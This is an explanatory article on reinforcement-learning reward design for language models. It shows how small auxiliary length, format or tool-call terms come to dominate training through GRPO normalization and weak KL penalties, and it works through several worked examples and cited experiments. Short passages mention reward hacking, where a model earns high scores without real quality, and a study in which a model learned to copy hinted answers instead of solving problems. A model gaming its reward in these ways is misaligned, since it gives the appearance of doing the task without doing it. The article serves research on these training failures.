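# How minor auxiliary reward terms come to dominate what a trained model does

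## Training a model on several rewards at once

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, once a model can already produce fluent text. They give the model a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, score its attempt, and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of the score usually rewards a main goal, such as a correct answer or a finished task, and the rest comes from small extra terms for length, format, style or efficiency. Occasionally, one of these small terms changes the model's behavior far more than its size would suggest, partly because of the arithmetic that turns scores into parameter changes.

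### From a score to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any prompt q, the policy assigns a probability π(o | q) to every possible response o. It generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A rollout is a single response sampled during training. When the model is an agent that takes many steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line, the rollout is the whole run.

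A reward is a number that scores a rollout. For mathematics and code, a program can compute it by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests. For open-ended writing, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on preferences between responses. Reward models are easier to exploit than such programs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores without the quality the scores are meant to measure.

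The update itself runs on the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. A rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage scales the change. In symbols, the parameters move in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and ∇ log π(oᵢ | q) is the direction of parameter change that makes that rollout more likely.

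Where does the baseline come from? An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second large network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a common choice. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. With Rᵢ for the reward of rollout i, the advantage is

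Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Every token in the rollout then receives this same advantage.

In a group of four rollouts for one mathematics problem, the main reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only the first rollout is correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.

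| Rollout | Main reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update strongly raises the probability of the first rollout and slightly lowers that of the other three. If three of the four had been correct, each correct rollout would have received +0.58 and the single failure −1.73. Papers differ slightly in how they calculate the standard deviation, but the choice makes little difference. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) divides the squared deviations by the size of the group, as in the calculation above. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia paper on training with several rewards, divides by one less in its examples, which would turn +1.73 into +1.50.

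Unanimous groups matter much more. In these, all four rollouts get the same main reward, because all are correct or all fail. Every deviation from the mean is zero, so with a main reward alone every advantage is also zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true even when every rollout is wrong. Some developers therefore drop these groups from the training batch.

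GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain in one update from changing a rollout's probability. The KL penalty, with coefficient β, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Developers have been weakening the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* to 0.001. The French company Mistral removed the penalty entirely in *Magistral* (2025), arguing that the policy diverged substantially anyway and that keeping a reference model in memory was not worth the compute. Without the penalty, no term in the objective pulls the policy back toward its earlier behavior if a reward trains it to do something unintended.

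### Why designers add more terms

A designer who cares about more than correctness usually writes the total reward as a weighted sum:

R = r_main + λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂

Here r_main is the main reward, r₁ and r₂ are auxiliary rewards, and each λ is a weight. A penalty is an auxiliary term that lowers the total. Liu and colleagues describe the usual practice as summing all the components and applying GRPO directly to the sum. The advantage formula is the same, except that the total replaces the main reward.

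The most ordinary reason for an extra reward term is that software has to read the answer. Mistral's checker for mathematics looks for a final answer inside a box, and its checker for code looks for a marked code block. Neither checker can use a correct solution that appears anywhere else. Similarly, an agent's tool call does nothing if it names a nonexistent tool or if the software cannot parse it.

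Length terms are meant to save money and waiting time. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys a large literature on models that generate long, redundant reasoning even for trivial questions, which wastes computing resources and slows the response. Those extra tokens also make training more expensive. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, and 43.8% of that went to generating rollouts.

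Developers also add rewards for qualities that users want beyond correct answers. Early versions of Mistral's model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response, which was coherent but not what users wanted to read. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics students, reports that training on accuracy alone produced correct answers with too little explanation, so the developers added a term that favors fuller explanations. Developers of coding agents add similar terms, such as the rewards for coding style and communication in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

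Another reason is that success can be rare, especially early in training. If every rollout in a group fails, the main reward supplies no signal, and the only signal comes from partial credit. *CAS* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer in valid format. A wrong answer in valid format still gets 0.2, and one that only reaches the answer tag gets 0.1. If all the answers in a group are wrong but only some are in valid format, those score above the mean and become more likely. The designers intended this, since a policy that cannot produce a readable answer can never be marked correct. But the signal in that group concerns only format, and because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, the update also makes the wrong reasoning in the correctly formatted rollouts more likely.

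Some auxiliary terms are meant to stop the model from exploiting the main reward. *What to Edit Next* (2026) trains a model to suggest edits to images, using a reward model that predicts which suggestions people will click. That score alone was easy to exploit with malformed, long or repetitive text, so the designers added terms for validity, plausible wording, length and diversity.

### What recipes look like in practice

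*Magistral* specifies the size of every reward term. A response in the wrong format gets 0 and no further grading. One in the right format gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. If the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language, the response earns another 0.1. A length penalty grows from 0 to 0.1 as the response approaches the maximum allowed length. A short, correctly formatted response in the same language as the problem thus scores 1.1 if its answer is correct and 0.2 if it is wrong.

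Newer recipes train agents, and their extra reward terms now cover agent behavior such as tool calls. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training separate expert models for several kinds of work and then merging them. The main reward measures how well the agent did the task. Three of the experts also lose points for malformed, invented or repeated tool calls. The published settings for these penalties are 0.3 and 0.05 for the office work expert, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the tool use and search experts.

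Some recipes use gating instead of simply adding rewards together. In its basic form, gating gives an auxiliary reward only when the rollout has met the main goal. Similarly, the tool-call penalty for the tool-use and search experts applies only to rollouts that are otherwise correct. The length penalty in *MiMo-V2.6* applies only to successful rollouts in groups where the success rate exceeds a threshold, so that the policy remains free to explore at length on hard problems. Mistral's format rule reverses the order by giving the correctness reward only to rollouts that have the required format.

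### "Minor" and "dominate"

A reward term is minor if its weight is small compared with the main reward's, or if it applies to only a small part of the training data. Mistral's language reward, at 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness, is minor in the first sense. A reward that applies only to one kind of conversation may be minor in the second sense, even at full weight. The format reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is not minor by weight, since it has the same weight as the accuracy reward.

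Designers often give auxiliary rewards small weights as a precaution, assuming that a small weight means a small influence. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a recipe for agents that use tools over several steps, gives its two main components a weight of 0.5 each and its three auxiliary ones 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1. It keeps the auxiliary weights small to avoid suppressing exploration early in training.

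A reward term dominates when the policy follows it at the expense of the main goal, for example by shortening its reasoning until it gets problems wrong. A term also dominates when it shapes behavior well outside the scope the designers intended, as when a habit meant for one setting appears everywhere. The extreme outcome is collapse, in which the policy falls into lasting degenerate behavior and loses the main reward as well.

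Some cases are borderline because the designers knowingly accept the loss in performance that an auxiliary reward causes, and calling this domination would be a stretch. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded its model for the proportion of words in the target language, found that this slightly reduced performance, and kept the reward because people found the result more readable.

### Weight, effective share and behavior

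Discussions of reward design tend to conflate the weight a designer assigns to a reward term, the term's effective share (how much of the training signal it actually supplies), and the behavior of the trained policy.

The advantage formula makes the gap between weight and effective share visible. Because the total reward is a sum, and GRPO divides the whole of it by one number, the advantage splits exactly into one piece per term. The piece that belongs to the first auxiliary reward is

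λ₁ (r₁,ᵢ − mean(r₁)) / std(R)

The weight λ is only one factor in this expression. The others depend on the policy's rollouts and change as it learns. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows that in some groups the division cancels λ almost completely. So a designer who fixes the weight at the start of training may not know the effective share a week later.

*K2-Horizon* is an unusually clear example because its developers logged the task score both with and without the tool-call penalties. Over the training of the office-work expert, the task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, a gain of 11.0 points. The score after penalties, which training optimized, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, a gain of 21.3 points. About half of the apparent progress was therefore penalty avoidance, even though the larger penalty was only 0.3 on a task score that runs up to 1. Most of that half came early, as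 the share of rollouts containing a malformed or invented tool call fell from 32.2% to 0.10% over training, with nearly all of the drop in the first 30 steps. A term's share of the reward gained only approximates its share of the training signal, but here it is a much better approximation than the penalty's weight.

The penalty did not dominate by the definition above. The bad calls nearly disappeared, as intended, and the agent also got better at its tasks. A large effective share can be harmless, or even useful, when the main goal requires the behavior it produces and the policy can learn that behavior quickly and completely.

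The tool-use expert trained with the same larger penalty of 0.3, but it made almost no malformed calls to penalize. Its software allowed only well-formed calls, and the base model already produced them, so only 81 of the run's 4.74 million calls were malformed.

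## Why a term's weight does not set its influence

The penalty of 0.3 taught the tool-use expert in *K2-Horizon* almost nothing. The reason does not depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and is easier to see if we leave that division out. A rollout's advantage is then its total reward minus the group's mean. Liu and colleagues note that two later methods, Dr. GRPO and the one behind DeepSeek-V3.2, compute it this way.

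A weight only scales the differences between rollouts in a term's reward, so it has no effect when every rollout in a group receives the same reward from that term. Such a reward raises each total and the group mean by the same amount and cancels when the mean is subtracted, whether it is 0.1 or 100. Mistral's format reward, for example, provides no training signal once every response is in the right format.

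### Variation and correlation

An idealized policy makes this exact. Suppose the policy holds one adjustable number, a logit, for every possible response to a prompt. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by making each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Suppose also that training follows the natural gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much its parameters do. Each update then adds to every logit the advantage of that response times a learning rate η, a result that *No Free Lunch* (2025), a paper on training models with internal feedback, gives as a lemma. For small steps, and with η absorbed into the unit of time, the probability of a response o changes at the rate

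dπ(o)/dt = π(o) (R(o) − E[R])

where R(o) is the total reward of that response and E[R] is the policy's average. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, in which a variant spreads in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the population's average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) and *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) both connect it to the training of policies.

What happens to the average score on one particular reward term, r_j? Multiplying both sides by r_j(o) and adding up over all responses gives

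dE[r_j]/dt = Cov(r_j, R) = Σ_k w_k Cov(r_j, r_k)

where w_k is the weight of term k, 1 for the main reward and λ for an auxiliary one. The covariance of two scores is positive if they tend to rise and fall together across responses. The covariance of a score with itself is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. With one auxiliary term, the two averages therefore change at these rates:

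main: Var(r_main) + λ Cov(r_main, r_aux)

auxiliary: λ Var(r_aux) + Cov(r_main, r_aux)

Here too, the weight is only one factor. A main reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's accuracy on the prompt. That is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 0.1 at 99%. Compare it with an auxiliary reward, also 0 or 1, that has a weight of 0.1 and that half the rollouts earn. If the two are uncorrelated, each term moves only its own average:

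| Accuracy on the prompt | Standard deviation of main reward | Rate for main reward | Rate for auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The auxiliary reward starts out ten times slower, as expected from its weight. Above about 97% accuracy it becomes the faster one, although its weight has not changed, because the policy has learned the main task. The table is symmetrical, so the auxiliary reward is also faster on prompts that the policy almost never gets right. An auxiliary reward of this kind also fades as the policy learns it, but a penalty applied to every token does not fade until rollout lengths stop varying.

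These covariances are calculated within a single prompt. If a policy always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its overall accuracy is 50%, but all the responses in each group get the same main reward, so the main reward provides no signal.

The correlation between the main and auxiliary scores can affect the auxiliary score more than the auxiliary term's weight does. In the first row of the table, a correlation of 0.2 gives a covariance of 0.05, so the main reward raises the auxiliary score twice as fast as the auxiliary reward does. With a correlation of −0.2, the auxiliary score falls even though the auxiliary term rewards increases in it.

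### Behavior with a weight of zero

The main reward can even spread a behavior that has no reward term of its own. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in the prompt that another person had suggested a particular answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%, and included a control with no hints. After 100 updates, they tested whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer.

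Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the effect stayed near zero. The sample question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Models learned to follow the hint only where doing so was correlated with being correct. Doing the arithmetic would have scored higher, but copying a letter was much easier for a model of this size to learn.

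This experiment also helps with an obvious worry about the covariance formula, which is that nobody trains language models with an exact natural gradient on separate logits. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that ordinary gradient ascent only resembles the replicator equation. Its update to each logit carries an extra factor of the response's own probability, so rare responses change more slowly. Soubki and colleagues avoid the problem by using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which holds for any update. For a property s that depends only on the prompt and the response,

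change in E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The natural gradient is the special case in which ω is roughly 1 plus the learning rate times the advantage. In the hint experiment, the sum of these covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model during GRPO training on arithmetic word problems, and the predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98.

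The Price equation, though, only accounts for change that has already happened. Calculating ω requires the updated policy, and the covariances shift as the policy changes, so a designer cannot predict the outcome of a long run from the first batch.

In practice, small auxiliary terms can lower a model's accuracy, most likely because the model uses one set of parameters for all prompts. The idealized policy leaves this out. Suppose the main reward is 0 or 1 and the auxiliary terms together vary by less than 1. Every correct response then outscores every wrong one, so on any single prompt the auxiliary terms can slow the idealized policy's gains in accuracy but never reverse them. A real model, however, may learn only to stop sooner on a problem that it always gets wrong, and it can then do the same on problems that it would have solved with more reasoning.

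### What a weak KL penalty does to a small weight

The covariance formula describes speed. A separate calculation gives the destination, the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end. With a KL penalty of coefficient β, the objective is

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. Define a new distribution π\* by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(R/β) and dividing by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

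π\*(o) = π_ref(o) exp(R(o)/β) / Z

Substituting this definition turns the objective into −β KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z. The second part does not depend on the policy. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to control theory, where Todorov derived it in 2007 for problems with KL control costs and Kappen reached related results independently in 2005. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) is an early statement of it for fine-tuning, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

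The constant Z cancels when two responses are compared. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as

log [π\*(o₁)/π\*(o₂)] = log [π_ref(o₁)/π_ref(o₂)] + (R(o₁) − R(o₂))/β

If two correct responses differ by one unit of an auxiliary score, their rewards differ by the term's weight, λ. The term therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by exp(λ/β), so its influence depends on λ/β rather than on λ alone.

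A weight λ of 0.01 is small beside a main reward of 1, but lowering β can greatly increase its effect without any change to the reward. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, λ/β is 0.25 and the odds of the rewarded style rise by a factor of 1.28. With β at 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, λ/β is 10 and the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. A style with odds of 1 to 22,000 under the reference model would end up at even odds.

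GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two kinds of good answer, one rewarded 0.75 and the other 1.0. The reference model was nearly seven times as likely to produce the lower-reward kind. The formula predicts that the trained policy's preference should switch at a β of about 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

At the optimum, a correct response is still strongly favored over a wrong one, because the main reward's pull, 1/β, is a hundred times larger than the auxiliary term's in this example. The small term decides between responses that are equally correct or equally wrong. Real training also stops well short of the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO as usually implemented may in effect penalize the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, which leads to a different optimum. For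 two equally correct kinds of response that start out equally likely, their formula for this penalty gives final odds of about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1, still a large effect for a weight of 0.01.

When β is zero, as in *Magistral*, there is no KL penalty, so with a reward of 0 or 1, every distribution over correct answers earns the maximum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the objective as completely flat over this set, which includes a policy that gives the same correct answer every time. The main reward is the same for all these policies, so any auxiliary term determines which is best. The best policy puts all its probability on the correct responses with the highest auxiliary score, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.000001.

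The weight then affects only how long this takes. In the idealized setting, T updates without a KL penalty multiply each response's starting probability by exp(ηTR), up to a constant. This is the formula for π\* with ηT in place of 1/β, so training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty. If λ is cut to a tenth, the auxiliary term needs ten times as many updates to produce the same odds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the pressure toward a narrow set of outcomes comes from maximizing expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

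### Easy terms are learned first

Terms also differ in how easily the policy can satisfy them. Writing less satisfies a length penalty on every prompt, so every group in a batch pushes the parameters in the same direction, whereas correctness requires something different for each problem. The covariance formula treats prompts separately, so it misses this effect, which can be large.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 91.5% of the model's responses exceeded that limit on AIME, a contest for strong high-school students. The length reward reached nearly its full value within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The same early pattern appeared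 with their proposed alternative to GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately.

The two weights were equal here, so the length reward was not minor. Would a smaller weight have restored the intended order? Liu and colleagues tested this on the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B by keeping the correctness weight at 1 and lowering the length weight in steps. These are the results with GRPO:

| Length weight | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
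|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 55.4% | 68.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 68.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 68.8% |

Even at a quarter of the highest weight, the term removed nearly all the long responses. The optimum under a KL penalty suggests a reason, since the term's effect there depends on λ/β. These runs used a β of 0.0005, so λ/β was 2,000 at the highest weight and 500 at the lowest, ignoring normalization. Either ratio is far more than enough to make the optimal policy favor a short correct answer over a long one.

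The weight still had some effect. AIME accuracy rose with each reduction in the weight, and the drop relative to the untrained model shrank from 5.2 points to 2.1. The 2024 exam has only 30 problems, so a one-point difference means little, but the direction is consistent. The damage was confined to the hardest benchmark, since average accuracy hardly changed.

All these runs normalized rewards within groups, so they don't show what happens without the division. Liu and colleagues removed it in another experiment, and the smaller reward term lost out to the larger one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools, with a format reward from 0 to 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. With ordinary GRPO, the model produced the correct format in 76.3% of test cases. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, below the model's 4.7% before training.

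The formats and nominal weights were the same in both versions. Without the division, the correctness reward had far more variance because of its wider range, up to 36 times as much for the same pattern of scores, while the format reward varied little because the model rarely produced the format. The drop from 4.7% to zero would follow if well-formatted rollouts tended to score worse on correctness, but Liu and colleagues do not report that correlation. Even an easy term can have little influence if its reward varies too little compared with the others.

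### When reweighting fails to steer

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev tested weights more directly in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their models turn a written description of a business process into a diagram, which receives three graded scores. The syntactic score measures whether the diagram obeys the notation's rules, the pragmatic score whether it is simple enough to understand, and the semantic score whether it matches a reference diagram. They trained two models with equal weights, and then with 60% of the weight on one score and 20% on each of the others.

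Llama 3.1 8B reached a syntactic score of 0.926 with equal weights, but only 0.662 with 60% of the weight on syntax. Emphasizing the pragmatic score also lowered it, from 0.934 to 0.813, and emphasizing the semantic score lowered it from 0.594 to 0.564.

The other model, Qwen 2.5 14B, drifted toward simple diagrams whichever score the weights favored. Its pragmatic score was 0.923 with equal weights, 0.930 with the emphasis on syntax, and 0.946 with the emphasis on the pragmatic score itself. It was highest, at 0.962, with the emphasis on semantics, and the semantic score fell slightly in that run. Rombach and colleagues attribute this to "optimization accessibility". The model can always raise the pragmatic score by drawing a smaller, plainer diagram, while matching an unseen reference diagram is hard. They also suggest that the emphasized score may have varied too little among the four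 candidates in each group to give a stable signal. If so, a large weight was multiplying a small variation, as in the covariance argument.

Rombach and colleagues ran two versions of the equal-weight reward that are mathematically identical but use separate code, so the difference between their scores gives a sense of the noise. For Llama, the two syntactic scores differed by 0.057 in the main setup. In the setup that skipped supervised fine-tuning, they were 0.839 and 0.664, a gap of 0.175. The lower score is almost exactly what Llama got when syntax had 60% of the weight. The averages also cover only valid diagrams, and the number of those varied widely between runs. The experiment therefore does not establish that emphasizing a score makes it worse, but it does show that a threefold weight was too weak to steer either model reliably. The training again normalized rewards within groups.

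### Which added rewards are harmless

Designers might hope for a kind of auxiliary reward that helps the policy learn without changing what it should ultimately do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, when that is possible. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. Every move from a state s to a state s′ then earns the extra reward

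F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. Adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every task. An added reward of any other form changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

The proof works because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Language models usually train with γ equal to 1, so the extra rewards along a rollout add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. The first state is the prompt and the last is the finished response, where the theorem requires the potential to be zero. The sum is therefore −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every rollout in the group and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Since GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, this kind of shaping would neither harm nor help the policy.

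A length penalty cannot be written as a potential-based reward term. Suppose a designer wants to subtract 0.001 per token and sets the potential to −0.001 times the number of tokens so far. Each new token then lowers the reward by 0.001, as intended. But the potential has to return to zero at the end, which adds the whole penalty back, so a 2,000-token response loses 2.0 and then regains 2.0. A format bonus has the same problem, because the potential can reward an opening tag early in the response only if it removes that reward at the end.

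No choice of potential avoids this. If two responses to the same prompt differ in total auxiliary reward, some possible main reward scores the one with less auxiliary reward higher by less than that difference, and adding the auxiliary term then reverses the ranking. Length and format terms are designed to give responses to the same prompt different scores.

When the main reward is 0 or 1, small auxiliary terms cannot make a wrong response score higher than a correct one. But if the policy cannot yet solve a problem, the highest-scoring response it can produce is a wrong answer that is short or neatly formatted.

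## How dividing by the group's spread enlarges a small term

The covariance formula left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. With that step included, a tiny auxiliary term can change the policy as much as one a hundred times larger. This happens in unanimous groups, where every response gets the same main reward, so the main reward supplies no signal.

### Eight correct answers

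Suppose a policy answers one mathematics problem eight times and is right every time. The responses range from 900 to 1,250 tokens in steps of 50. Each earns a main reward of 1, less a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. The shortest response scores 0.991 and the longest 0.9875, a difference of 0.0035.

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 0.98925, which leaves the shortest response with +0.00175. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is just 0.001146 because only the penalty varies. The shortest response gets an advantage of 0.00175 / 0.001146, or +1.53, and the longest gets −1.53. For comparison, the only correct answer in a group of four gets +1.73.

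With a penalty of 1.0 per 1,000 tokens, the shortest response's reward is 0.175 above the group mean and the standard deviation is 0.1146, so its advantage is again +1.53.

The same holds for any auxiliary score b. In a unanimous group every rollout has the same main reward c, so its total is c + λbᵢ. The group's mean is c + λb̄ and its standard deviation is λs, where b̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the auxiliary score alone. The advantage is then

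Aᵢ = λ(bᵢ − b̄) / (λs) = (bᵢ − b̄) / s

and the weight has cancelled. Several papers derived this in 2026, among them Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, both about length penalties.

Suppose instead that four of the eight answers are wrong, and that the right and wrong ones are equally long on average. The standard deviation is then about 0.5, nearly all of it from correctness. The shortest response's length term is still 0.00175 above the group's average, but this adds only 0.0035 to its advantage, less than 1/400 of what it added in the unanimous group. Even with only one wrong answer, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the length term adds about 0.005.

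*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* works through both cases for a method that trains without reference answers. A response earns +1 if it agrees with the group's most common answer and −1 if it does not. Agreeing responses also receive an auxiliary score, based on the model's own token probabilities, with a λ of 0.1. A cap keeps this adjustment within 0.05, so every agreeing response outscores every disagreeing one by at least 1.95. In a mixed group, the reward minus the mean is

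2(gᵢ − ḡ) + λ(bᵢ − b̄)

where g is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation depends on both parts, so λ generally does not cancel. The cap protects the ranking of responses, but it does not limit the auxiliary term's share of the advantage once all eight agree. They may also all agree on a wrong answer.

### The small constant in the denominator

Implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In a unanimous group the exact advantage is therefore

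Aᵢ = (bᵢ − b̄) / (s + ε/λ)

In principle a designer can weaken the term by making λ so small that ε/λ becomes comparable to s. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* uses an ε of 0.000001. With that value, the length term contributes the following to the shortest response's advantage:

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | All eight correct | Four correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.53 | +0.34 |
| 0.01 | +1.53 | +0.0035 |
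| 0.0001 | +1.40 | +0.000035 |
| 0.00001 | +0.82 | +0.0000035 |
| 0.000001 | +0.16 | +0.00000035 |

To halve the effect in the unanimous group, the designer would have to cut the penalty from 0.01 to about 0.000009, a factor of more than 1,100. By then it would do practically nothing in mixed groups. No single weight gives the term a modest influence in both. (The paper's code also divides the squared deviations by seven rather than eight, which turns +1.53 into +1.43.)

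The weight can still matter over a whole training run, because most runs contain mixed groups. Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and penalized the tokens it wrote after settling on an answer. They compared penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per token. After 250 steps, the smaller penalty gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. Neither penalty was minor, since these passages averaged about 1,400 tokens at the start, making the average total penalties about 0.28 and 0.70. Terms of that size have a substantial influence in mixed groups, where changing the weight has the effect designers expect.

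### Why the division looks harmless

When the only reward is a main reward of 0 or 1, the division does little damage. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation ranges from 0.33, when one or seven are correct, to 0.5, when four are. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on models that recommend lists of items, points out that the scaling therefore stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant.

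Finer-grained rewards are riskier. The same paper considers rewarding an item by the fraction of people who named it. If the only difference within a group is that one list contains an item named by one person out of 40, that item earns the same advantage as one named by all 40 would. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Another run, on a different model and with length controlled, trained normally, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

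This can happen even when the rewards are not exactly equal. Reward models give each response a slightly different score, and some of the difference is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that when the scores are tightly clustered, dividing by their spread magnifies the noise into advantages of order one. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the model's responses, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

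### How the auxiliary term takes over as accuracy rises

If a policy solves a prompt with probability p and its rollouts are independent, all eight are correct with probability p⁸. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives p^G + (1 − p)^G as the probability that a group of G rollouts is either all correct or all wrong.

This probability also gives a tiny term's effective share. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages in every group a variance of 1. In a unanimous group, all of that variance comes from the auxiliary term, and in a mixed group almost none does. Measured by squared advantage, the term's share of the training signal is therefore about equal to the fraction of groups that are unanimous, whatever its weight. For the length penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens:

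| Accuracy on the prompt | All eight correct | Length term's share, with division | Length term's share, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0006% |
| 70% | 6% | 6% | 0.0007% |
| 90% | 43% | 43% | 0.002% |
| 95% | 66% | 66% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 92% | 92% | 0.015% |

Dividing by the group's spread makes a penalty that hardly matters at 70% accuracy supply most of the signal at 95%, even though its weight hasn't changed. Without the division, the penalty's share of the signal still grows as the main reward stops varying, but it stays tiny.

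A real batch mixes easy and hard prompts, which makes unanimous groups more common than its average accuracy suggests. If half the prompts are always solved and the other half are solved 40% of the time, average accuracy is 70%, but about 51% of groups are unanimous, compared with 6% if every prompt were solved 70% of the time. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted unanimous groups in a standard GRPO run on the MATH dataset, also with groups of eight. The reward did not vary in 53.6% of groups early in training, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

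Wei and colleagues report a similar shift in a run that trained for both accuracy and length. In the first 50 updates, 66% of groups had at least six correct answers out of eight. In the last 100 updates, 80% did. Another 8% still had no correct answers, which would be almost impossible if every prompt were equally hard.

In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in agents trained to operate a phone from screenshots. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% at the start of GRPO training to 48% in the later stages. They attribute the rise to the policy becoming more deterministic, so that its rollouts for the same screen increasingly earn the same reward.

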